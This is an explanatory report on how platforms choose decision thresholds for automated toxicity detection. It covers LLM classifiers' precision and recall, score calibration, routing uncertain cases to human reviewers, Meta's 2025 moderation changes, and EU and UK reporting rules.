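On Mastodon, Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged about a third of the conversations, with a false positive rate of about 11%. Dolphin 3, a small model that a community can run itself, flagged almost three quarters, with a false positive rate of about 60%. Leonidou and colleagues argue that Dolphin's high recall suits a first filter, because missing a toxic conversation harms a community more than a false alarm does. But if Dolphin's rates held on a server where 2% of conversations are toxic, moderators would have to read about 60% of all conversations.

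Some of these models may differ mainly in their hidden threshold. On Mastodon, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 23 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and its false positive rate was 13 points higher. Gemini might have matched it with a lower threshold for labeling a conversation toxic. Dolphin does look weaker, since its recall was less than four points higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, while its false positive rate was 23 points higher.

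The prompt told every model to "default to NON-TOXIC" when it was unsure, unless the text was explicitly harmful. That probably lowered recall, and on Pleroma six of the seven models flagged well under half of the conversations. Nobody tested the prompt without this instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The reference labels again came from Detoxify's scores and the default rule, so human moderators might also have accepted some of the toxic conversations that the models missed.

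### Describing the labelling rule made the models stricter

Leonidou and colleagues also added the labelling rule to the prompt for the three strongest models. For both platforms, they tested each model on conversations from its own server and on a set shared between servers. Macro-F1 fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Recall fell by 2 to 11 points, and precision changed by at most 3 points.

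They suggest that numerical conditions make the models more conservative, but their published prompt contains no numbers. It calls a conversation toxic if the first post is toxic or if the number and share of toxic replies are both "high enough". Under the actual settings, one toxic reply was enough to make any thread with up to 100 replies count as toxic. "High enough" could reasonably be taken to mean several toxic replies, so the prompt may have been stricter than the rule. An instruction to flag any conversation with at least one toxic post would have been more accurate and might well have raised recall.

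On Pleroma, the prompt change seems to have affected GPT-5.6 Sol much as raising a decision threshold would. Recall fell from 63% to 52%, and the false positive rate fell from about 14% to 11%. About 77% of the flags that disappeared had been correct, compared with 82% of all its flags under the original prompt.

### Context and examples

Giving a model more information about a comment can change both the model's operating point and how well it tells toxic comments from harmless ones. For *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) labelled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, 51% of them as toxic. They asked four models for a 0 or a 1, first showing them only the comment and then adding a short description of the video.

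| Model | Comment alone: precision / recall | False positive rate | With context: precision / recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% / 65% | 15% | 80% / 79% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% / 58% | 4% | 94% / 69% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% / 60% | 9% | 86% / 79% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% / 52% | 4% | 90% / 63% | 8% |

Adding context to the prompt raised recall by 11 to 18 points, and every model also flagged more harmless comments. All four models missed "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the prompt explained that the video showed a politician struggling through an interview. But once the prompt described a football match, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini flagged a harmless joke that a player deserved veteran status for a foul.

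If context had only lowered the hidden threshold, the additional flags would probably have been less accurate than the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern, as 71% of its net additional flags were correct, compared with 82% of its earlier flags. For GPT-4.1, 93% of the net additional flags were correct, almost the same share as before, so the description probably helped it recognise toxic comments.

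If the base rate were 2% and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4.1's precision would be 23% with or without context. A platform that receives a score could raise the threshold, but one that receives only a 0 or a 1 would have to rewrite the prompt and measure the result again.

A language model can predict one label too often even when its prompt includes equal numbers of examples of each. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked GPT-4o to forecast whether discussions between Wikipedia editors would derail, giving it two examples that derailed and two that did not. Half of the discussions derailed, but GPT-4o predicted derailment for 73.6%. Its recall was 89% and its precision 60%, which implies a false positive rate of about 58%.

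In the study of romance-game communities, the same model flagged very few Reddit posts and missed most of the toxic ones. Forecasting an attack is a different task from recognising a toxic post, and the prompts and data also differed. Still, if a model flagged too much in one published test, a platform can't assume it will do the same with the platform's own prompt.

### Recovering a score

There are three common ways to get a score from a language model. The most direct is to read the probabilities of the two labels. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, supply the beginning of the model's answer, up to the point where the label belongs, and read the probability of each label as the next token. They then rescale the two so that they add up to one:

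**score = P(toxic) / (P(toxic) + P(non-toxic))**

If the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.36, the score is 0.60. The usual one-word answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 on this score, but the platform can choose a different threshold. This works only if the provider discloses the probabilities, which Hu could not obtain for GPT-5.4 mini.

The model can also output a confidence percentage with its label. An answer of "toxic, 80%" becomes a toxicity score of 0.80, and "non-toxic, 80%" becomes 0.20. This works with any model, but models tend to output only a few round values.

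The remaining option is to allow some randomness, ask the same question several times and use the share of "toxic" answers as the score. Five answers give only six possible scores and cost five times as much as one. A strict threshold often depends on telling a score of 0.97 from one of 0.999, which would take hundreds of answers.

Zhang and colleagues' own forecasting method uses repeated sampling differently. They trained a language model, Mistral 7B, to write possible continuations of a conversation, and a classifier then judged whether each continuation ended in an attack. With five continuations, they used the majority judgment as the forecast. On the Wikipedia discussions, this gave 68% precision and 80% recall, compared with 66% and 76% for a single continuation. Both rose, so the extra samples did more than shift the operating point. The number of continuations judged to end in an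 attack is also a score, and requiring four out of five instead of three would be a stricter threshold, but Zhang and colleagues report only the majority vote.

### Calibration and ranking

Hu found that all six general-purpose models tested were overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged 20 percentage points with token probabilities (range 13 to 37) and 11 with stated confidence (range 4 to 19). Every model had a smaller error with stated confidence.

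But token probabilities were best at ranking right answers above wrong ones for all six models. Agreement among five sampled answers was a weaker signal. The models were small by 2026 standards, and most of the texts were not social media conversations.

Other comparisons have had different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one earlier study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. It also shows that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the signal they tested, because a model can be well calibrated on one signal and poorly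 calibrated on another.

Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen on labelled data. For Llama 3.1 the constant was 9, which turns a score of 99% into 62%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It keeps the texts in the same order and leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so the default threshold still flags the same texts. Half of Hu's texts were harmful, so the corrected scores would be far too high on a platform where toxicity is rare.

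For setting a threshold, it matters more that the scores rank texts well and take many different values. Chegini and colleagues tested this on chatbot prompts and replies. They set the threshold to flag at most 1% of the safe texts, then measured how many unsafe ones the model QwQ-32B still caught.

| Score | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
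| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On five of the nine datasets, stated confidence without reasoning caught nothing. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, so the likely cause is that stated confidence takes few distinct values. If a model gives its highest confidence to 3% of the safe texts, a threshold must either flag all of those texts or flag nothing, and only flagging nothing keeps the false positive rate below 1%.

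Letting the model reason before it answers usually improved accuracy at the default threshold, but it pushed the token probabilities towards 0 and 1. In one example, the model's probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A strict threshold can't remove such an error without also removing many correct flags.

Chegini and colleagues also tried putting a threshold in the prompt by telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one set of chatbot prompts, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, still measured at a false positive rate of 1%. Since that rate was fixed, the instruction must have changed how the model ranked the texts, which a threshold on a score doesn't do. The instruction may be worth using, but there is no reason to expect that 90% of the resulting flags will be correct.

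### One model, two ways of asking

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* shows how far the operating point can move when only the form of the question changes. System One models take instructions in ordinary language but return a structured result instead of text. The benchmark tested two of them, Jev and Laya, on 14,123 HateXplain posts, about 42% of which were labelled offensive. In one version of the question, the model chose between two labels. In the other, it gave a probability that the post was offensive, and anything above 50% counted as a flag. The benchmark repeated both versions with five similar labelled posts added as examples.

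| Model | Question | Examples | Precision | Recall | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | choose a label | none | 72% | 6% | 4% |
| Laya | give a probability | none | 49% | 70% | 61% |
| Laya | choose a label | five | 48% | 71% | 62% |
| Laya | give a probability | five | 43% | 98% | 97% |
| Jev | choose a label | none | 51% | 91% | 75% |
| Jev | give a probability | none | 49% | 94% | 81% |
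| Jev | choose a label | five | 57% | 78% | 57% |
| Jev | give a probability | five | 54% | 86% | 67% |

Without examples, Laya flagged 4% of the posts when it chose a label and 61% when it gave a probability. The first result alone would make it look like a very cautious detector. Jev's flagging rate differed much less between the two formats. Adding examples made Laya flag more posts and Jev fewer, so it does not move the operating point in a predictable direction.

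With the examples, Laya's probabilities became worse at separating toxic posts from the rest. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.60 to 0.52, barely better than chance. F1 rose from 57% to 59%, but flagging every post would also have scored about 59%.

On posts from Bluesky, the examples instead improved Laya's ranking, raising the ROC area for its probabilities from 0.66 to 0.72. But accuracy fell from 62% to 51% because Laya now flagged most of the safe posts as well. A threshold above 50% could remove many of these false flags and keep the better ranking.

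## Choosing a threshold for removal, hiding or human review

Common rules for choosing a decision threshold can lead to different choices even with the same classifier and test data. The next table applies five of these rules to the invented platform's strict, middle and lenient thresholds.

| Rule | Strict | Middle | Lenient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 98.5% | 97.4% | 94.7% | strict |
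| Highest F1 | 57% | 52% | 38% | strict |
| Highest recall with a precision of at least 40% | 67% precision | 42% precision | 25% precision | middle |
| Highest recall with at most 4,000 reviews a day | 1,490 flags | 3,360 flags | 6,500 flags | middle |
| Lowest cost if one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | 20,490 | 13,960 | 12,900 | lenient |

Many systems keep a threshold of 0.5. With calibrated scores, where 0.5 means an even chance that the conversation is toxic, this gives the highest accuracy. But the system then ignores every conversation scored as more likely harmless than toxic, including the 400 toxic ones between the strict and middle thresholds.

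A target precision is easy to explain to users and staff, but it is an average over all flags. The middle threshold meets the 40% target, although only 21% of the flags it adds to the strict threshold's flags are correct.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a false alarm costs c, a miss costs d, and correct verdicts cost nothing. If a conversation has a probability p of being toxic, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pd. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)c < pd, which rearranges to:

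**flag if p > c / (c + d)**

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

The rule needs scores that are calibrated for the platform's own traffic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity on a test set that is half toxic. If the base rate drops to 2% and nothing else changes, the odds of 7 to 3 shrink by a factor of 49 and the chance falls to about 4.5%, so a platform that still treated the score as a 70% chance would flag far too much.

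Without calibrated scores, a platform can compare thresholds by counting errors on labelled conversations. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one adds about 7.4 false alarms for every miss it removes, so it is an improvement only if a miss is worse than 7.4 false alarms. The middle threshold is the best of the three if a miss is as bad as 3.7 to 14.7 false alarms. Below that range the strict threshold is best, and above it the lenient one is. If each miss counts as 10 false alarms, the weighted error total is 10,490 for strict, 7,960 for middle and 8,900 for lenient.

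Choosing the threshold by F1 also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of toxic conversations. One more flag, with a chance p of being correct, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 90% should flag above 0.45, which treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. One that can reach only 40% should flag above 0.2, which treats a miss as four times as bad. There is no obvious reason why misses should matter more when the classifier is worse.

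Nobody can measure c and d precisely, but a platform's managers can work out what their choice of threshold implies about them and ask whether they agree. If they keep the strict threshold when they could use the middle one, they are acting as if a miss were less than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Review capacity

If people check every flag, they review 1,490 conversations a day at the strict threshold and 6,500 at the lenient one. If each reviewer handles 300 a day, the strict threshold requires 5 reviewers and the lenient one requires 22.

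A lenient threshold can make a small team less effective. Five reviewers reading the lenient queue in order of arrival would get through 1,500 of its 6,500 conversations and find about 370 toxic ones, compared with 1,000 under the strict threshold. Sorting the lenient queue by score solves this. The team's capacity then determines the cutoff, and the team reads almost exactly the conversations that the strict threshold would have selected.

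That threshold may need to change when the base rate of toxic conversations changes. If an election doubled the base rate to 4%, the strict threshold would flag 2,480 conversations instead of 1,490, and five reviewers would have to leave almost 1,000 unread.

Costs still matter when the platform decides how many reviewers to employ. A sixth reviewer, reading the next 300 conversations below the strict threshold, would find about 64 toxic ones, while a reviewer added after the team had reached the middle threshold would find about 19.

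### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Sorting by score gives reviewers the conversations the classifier rates as most likely toxic. This makes sense if a person must approve every removal. If the system acts automatically, though, people who review the highest-scoring conversations will mostly be confirming correct decisions.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the alternative of sending people the comments with scores closest to 0.5. They ranked comments by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends. Their measure of success was review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. It feeds directly into the accuracy of the whole system:

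**system accuracy = classifier accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency**

At the invented platform's strict threshold, accuracy is 98.5%. If people reviewed 1% of conversations and corrected the classifier's decision on 30% of those, system accuracy would rise to 98.8%.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained several versions of the language model BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussions, then simulated reviewers who could read between 0.1% and 20% of all comments. Reviewing uncertain comments instead of the highest-scoring ones raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points at some workloads. On the Wikipedia comments, this switch improved the system's ROC area more than any change to the model did. When reviewers could read a large share of the comments, reviewing the highest scores was more efficient. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because the classifier made more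 false alarms than misses, and a long enough list of high scores contains most of the false alarms.

The simulated reviewers were always right, which favours sending them uncertain cases. A person can help when a score near 0.5 means that the classifier has seen too few similar comments. But such a score can also mean that people disagree about these comments, and then the verdict may depend mostly on who reviews them. Reviewing uncertain cases also misses confident mistakes, such as a high score for a slur that its targets use among themselves.

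The midpoint of 0.5 is right only if both errors cost the same. Suppose a review costs r and always gives the right answer. It is cheaper than leaving the conversation alone if r < pd, and cheaper than acting automatically if r < (1 − p)c. The platform should therefore ask a person when:

**r / d < p < 1 − r / c**

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a human review, 20 to a wrongful removal and 50 to a missed toxic comment. People should then review every comment whose probability of being toxic is between 2% and 95%. The system can ignore comments below that range and remove those above it. Review is most useful at a probability of c / (c + d), where c is the loss from a wrongful removal and d is the loss from a miss. Here that is 29%, where ignoring a comment and removing it have the same expected loss.

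Since 2021, language models have taken over some of this work. GLiNER Guard, the small chatbot filter from 2026, sends its uncertain cases to a larger model instead of a person. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company's language models remove items from the review queue when they are highly confident that the items don't break the rules, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

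### Several scores, each with its own threshold

Some platforms buy scores from a moderation service that rates each item separately for things like weapons, rude gestures or different kinds of hate speech. The platform then combines the scores with its own rule, such as "remove if any score is above its threshold". If its policy changes, the platform can rewrite the rule without retraining a model, but it has many thresholds to set.

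Setting each category's threshold separately loses recall, because false alarms from all categories count against the same overall precision. Suppose the lowest-scoring flags for racist abuse are 60% correct and those for sexist abuse are 20% correct. Lowering the threshold for racist abuse a little and raising the one for sexist abuse catches more abuse with the same number of false alarms. If the categories do not overlap, the best thresholds are those at which the lowest-scoring flags are equally precise in every category.

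Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, automated this search. Their method looks for the highest recall at a target precision, and they suggest using the precision of human moderators as the minimum target. With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes no verdicts, so an optimiser has no indication of which way to move it. They therefore replaced the cut-off with a smooth curve near the threshold during the search and added a penalty whenever precision fell below the target.

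They tested two uses on 3,737 Korean texts with scores for nine kinds of hate speech. In the first, the system removes harmful texts automatically. In the second, it skips clearly harmless texts so that nobody has to read them. For this second use, precision is the share of skipped texts that really are harmless. The table gives the best recall their method reached across the settings they tried.

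| Target precision | Removal: 0.5 for every score | Removal: joint tuning | Removal: model trained for the policy | Skipping: joint tuning | Skipping: model trained for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 30.8% | 27.6% |
| 95% | misses target | 85.1% | 86.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 97.5% | misses target | 74.5% | 78.6% | 14.4% | 2.4% |

Joint tuning took only seconds and did about as well as a model trained for the exact policy. But Son and colleagues appear to have tuned and measured the thresholds on the same texts, so precision on new texts would probably fall somewhat short of the target. On 23,596 moderated items from the video chat app Azar, joint tuning caught 6.5% more harmful content than thresholds set by the company's experts, at a precision of 98.5%.

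The targets for skipping would not suit ordinary traffic. The published recall figures imply that only about a quarter of the Korean texts were harmless, whereas 98% of conversations on the invented platform are. A program that skipped every conversation there would meet even the 97.5% target while missing all the toxic ones. A platform like that should instead limit the share of toxic conversations it skips.

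### Hiding at one score, deleting at a higher one

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the platform does with a flag. A wrongful deletion silences somebody, while an unnecessary prompt to reconsider a reply takes a few seconds. A platform can therefore use several thresholds on the same score, with milder actions at lower scores. The invented platform might do this:

| Range of scores | Conversations a day | Toxic | Possible action |
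|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 1,490 | 67% | hide until a person has checked |
| Between middle and strict | 1,870 | 21% | leave visible, but send to a reviewer |
| Between lenient and middle | 3,140 | 6% | ask people to reconsider before they reply |

The precision of each action should be calculated only from the conversations in that action's score range. Automatic deletion would need a fourth, higher threshold. If the platform wanted 90% of deletions to be correct and deletion could catch 30% of toxic conversations, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.07%.

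Prompts can work even though people are free to ignore them. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, cite an evaluation of Twitter's prompt in which users deleted 9% of the offensive tweets and revised 22%. One drawback raised in their own workshops with moderators, researchers and people who had sent toxic messages is that some users might treat a toxicity warning as a score to beat.

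Facebook has used two thresholds for comments that may incite violence. Above the first, it hid a comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above the second, it deleted the comment and warned the writer, and repeat offenders could not post for 24 hours. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) measured how these actions affected later behaviour, using 412 million public comments that US adults posted in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

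The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments that score just above the deletion threshold with comments that score just below it. These comments are much alike, but Facebook usually deletes only those above the threshold. If later behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, deletion is the likely cause. Comparing deleted comments with all others would have been misleading, because threads with a violent comment are already more heated.

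The threshold did not settle every case. User reports could get a lower-scoring comment deleted, and other systems could protect a higher-scoring one. In this "fuzzy" version of the design, the researchers divide one jump by another:

**effect of deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the chance of deletion**

For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 10% to 80% at the threshold and the average number of later violations falls from 1.5 to 0.8, the estimated effect is −0.7 / 0.7 = −1, or one fewer violation per deletion. For each thread, and separately for each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold.

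The next table shows the effect of deletion. A violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations, threads with up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments, same threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Violations by a first-time offender in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Comments by a first-time offender in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

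Violations in the shorter threads also fell by 0.88 among people other than the writer of the deleted comment, partly because people wrote much less. The figures imply that violations per 100 later comments also fell, from about 5.4 without deletion to 3.8 with it, but this drop is much smaller than the drop in the total. Among first-time offenders, the effect on violations lasted for at least 28 days, while the effect on how much they wrote faded.

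In threads that already had more than 20 comments, deletion had no significant effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 fewer violations to 7.6 more, which is too wide to show that deletion does nothing there. Hiding had no significant effect either. Its estimate for shorter threads is much more precise, with an interval from 0.10 fewer violations to 0.14 more, which rules out an effect close to that of deletion.

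These estimates apply only near the two thresholds. Facebook deletes nearly all comments with much higher scores, so there are no similar comments left to compare them with. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold. Because Facebook hides comments just below the deletion threshold, they compared deletion with hiding. Deleting a comment instead of leaving it fully visible may have a larger effect.

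Borderline comments are the right ones to study when a platform is considering a small change to its threshold, because those are the comments it would treat differently. The study gives no figure for how many of them broke the rules.

### What Reddit and Meta have chosen

Reddit lets each community choose its own threshold. Moderators can set the harassment filter to "low" or "high" and list up to 15 keywords for it to ignore, Slashdot reports. Content the filter catches appears in the moderation queue under the label "potential harassment", so choosing "high" gives volunteer moderators more to review.

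Meta changed its moderation settings for whole countries at once. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies*. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user's report before acting. It also changed its hate speech policy, as part of a package meant to allow more speech. Because Meta changed the decision threshold, the selection filter and the tolerance threshold within a few months, it is very hard to separate their effects.

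Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, not counting large spam attacks. In the United States, the number of mistakes then fell by half within one quarter, and by more than 75% by the summer, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean better decisions, because precision stays the same if removals and mistakes both halve. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. Removals of hateful content and bullying had fallen by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

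Later figures answer part of this objection because they measure precision directly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These are averages over all kinds of violation, and precision could be much lower for bullying than for nudity.

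Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. This figure describes the same mistakes as the one wrong removal in ten, but it is much smaller because it is a share of all content, not just of removed content. For every hundred billion posts and comments, 0.1% would be 100 million.

Meta does not pair its precision figures with recall. It publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to violating content its systems have not removed. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content changed much more:

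| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | events in the news |

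There was also a rise in the second quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. So Meta gained at least some of the precision by giving up recall. It's impossible to tell how much, because the reviewers' labelling also changed. Platforms can also improve detection without changing the threshold. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta began using language models to find what its older systems had missed.

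Some changes in the error rate are unintended. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

### The dispute over which mistake is worse

The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes", and pointed to reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Wrongful removals do more harm when they repeatedly affect the same people. In SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith argues that whether a statement is criminal often depends on information beyond the post and whatever platform data a filter may have. He says that even a few false positives can amount to disproportionate interference with free expression, and that people should be able to predict whether a platform will block what they write.

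The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, gave the opposite warning. Its report *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that Meta's changes could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That was a forecast of what Meta might stop doing, and the later prevalence of bullying suggests that the effect on the average user was modest. But the average user is rarely the target, and the people being bullied would have felt most of the early rise in bullying, which was about 15% using the midpoints of Meta's ranges.

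Waiting for reports also shifts work to the victims. ADL's *Tools Against Harassment Empowering Content Creators* found that professional content creators find moderating hateful comments stressful and laborious. They fear that too little moderation invites more hate and that too much may drive away their audience.

If deleting a violent comment prevents almost one further violation in a short thread, as the Facebook study suggests, then missing one allows more harm than that comment does by itself. But deletion also reduced the number of comments other people wrote in those threads by about seven, and most of the missing comments probably broke no rule. Whether that is a loss depends on what they would have said, which the study did not examine.

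The free-expression case seems stronger for automatic deletion of merely rude conversations, because the platform could hide them or ask for a review instead. Missing a credible threat is so harmful that a much lower threshold for review is easy to justify. A single threshold for all kinds of toxicity would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

### What EU and UK rules require

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose how well their automated moderation works, but sets no minimum performance. According to the European Commission, platforms' reports should include these systems' accuracy and error rate. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) presents as a way to make the reports comparable.

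The hypothetical platform could report its error rate at the strict threshold as 0.5%, 1.5%, 33% or 50%, depending on the denominator, so readers still need to check which one it used.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first reports in the new format from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU with the 630 million individual moderation decisions that the same platforms had sent to a public EU database for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some gave conflicting information in their reports and the database. X took a median of 31 days to submit a decision, and TikTok almost 18. The database describes each decision but does not include the content, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a removal was right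 or to measure the precision of the moderation.

In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. According to the UK government, a platform that follows the relevant code counts as complying, but platforms may use other measures if they can show that these are equally effective. Under the code on illegal content, providers should set and record their own targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation decisions.

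In 2025 Ofcom proposed going further for some kinds of illegal content, including fraud, grooming and the encouragement of suicide. In its draft, it asked larger platforms to configure detection technology for an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". They would have had to consider how common the content was on their service, what share of detections were false and how well they could catch those mistakes afterwards. People would review an "appropriate proportion" of detections, starting with those most likely to be false positives.

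These are sensible factors, and no single required precision would suit every platform, because base rates differ too much. But the draft gave no numbers, and Smith objected that two similar services could reach completely different conclusions about how much lawful speech they may block. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends technology that can detect previously unknown images of child sexual abuse, and the matching of uploads against known terrorist material. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on automated detection of a broader range of harms. Its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) advises the government on minimum standards of accuracy, but only for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse. Neither these standards nor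 the EU's reporting rules set a threshold for conversations that are toxic but legal.

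## Why a threshold set in one place can fail in another

When no law or standard prescribes a threshold, platforms often borrow one. Coral's *Toxic Comments* gives news sites a default cut-off of 0.8 on Perspective's score, and a company that expands abroad may keep the setting it uses at home. The borrowed threshold can fail because toxic conversations are rarer or more common in the new place, the same score means something different there, or the local moderators have different norms.

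Suppose three other platforms copy the invented platform's classifier and its strict threshold.

| Where the threshold is used | Flags per 100,000 conversations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented platform | 1,490 | 67% | 50% |
| A quieter platform, where 0.5% are toxic | 750 | 33% | 50% |
| A platform where the scores run higher | 3,360 | 42% | 70% |
| A platform whose moderators accept mild insults | 1,490 | 57% | 61% |

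Precision drops in all three cases, so a drop alone can't identify the cause. Counting the flags helps distinguish the cases and requires no labelling. The count halves on the quieter platform, more than doubles where scores run higher, and stays the same where only the norms differ. The opposite changes usually raise precision, and the flag count again differs between them. More toxic conversations bring more flags, lower scores bring fewer, and stricter moderators leave the number unchanged.

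Labelling 200 randomly chosen flags is enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points. But fewer flags and lower precision can mean either that the platform is quieter or that the classifier recognises local toxicity less well. Measuring recall can distinguish the two, because recall stays at 50% on the quieter platform, but it is harder to estimate. On the invented platform, 1,000 random unflagged conversations would contain about 10 toxic ones, and finding 10 would be consistent with a recall anywhere from 36% to 68%. Sampling high-scoring conversations more often, as Pinterest does, gives a better estimate for the same amount of labelling.

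Two causes can also act at once and cancel each other out, so it helps to label the sample twice, once by local norms and once by the original definition. If recall and the false positive rate under the original definition match the old figures, the scores have carried over to the new setting. Any difference between the two sets of labels comes from norms.

### Calibration and recalibration

To check whether scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity, a platform can group labelled conversations by score and count the toxic ones. Here is an invented result from a new platform:

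| Score | Conversations labelled | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 | 100 | 15 |
| about 0.7 | 100 | 35 |
| about 0.9 | 100 | 60 |

The scores are 0.30 to 0.35 too high. Recalibration replaces 0.5 with 0.15, 0.7 with 0.35 and 0.9 with 0.60, and interpolates between those values. To flag conversations that are more likely toxic than not, the platform has to raise its threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to about 0.82. Recalibration doesn't change the precision-recall curve, because it keeps the conversations in the same order.

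If only the base rate has changed, the platform can correct the scores without checking each score range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the correction as a shift in the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds:

**new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)**

Suppose the base rate falls from 10% to 2%. The odds that a conversation with a given score is toxic are then multiplied by (2/98) / (10/90), or 0.18, so a threshold of 0.5 would have to rise to 0.84 to flag conversations at the same probability of being toxic. This works only if toxic and harmless conversations each get the same scores as before. If either group scores higher, the platform needs labeled conversations from the new setting to choose a threshold.

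A platform may not need many labelled examples to recalibrate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. But if 2% of a platform's conversations are toxic, a random sample of 50 would contain only about one toxic conversation, so the platform would have to choose most of its examples from conversations that score near its threshold.

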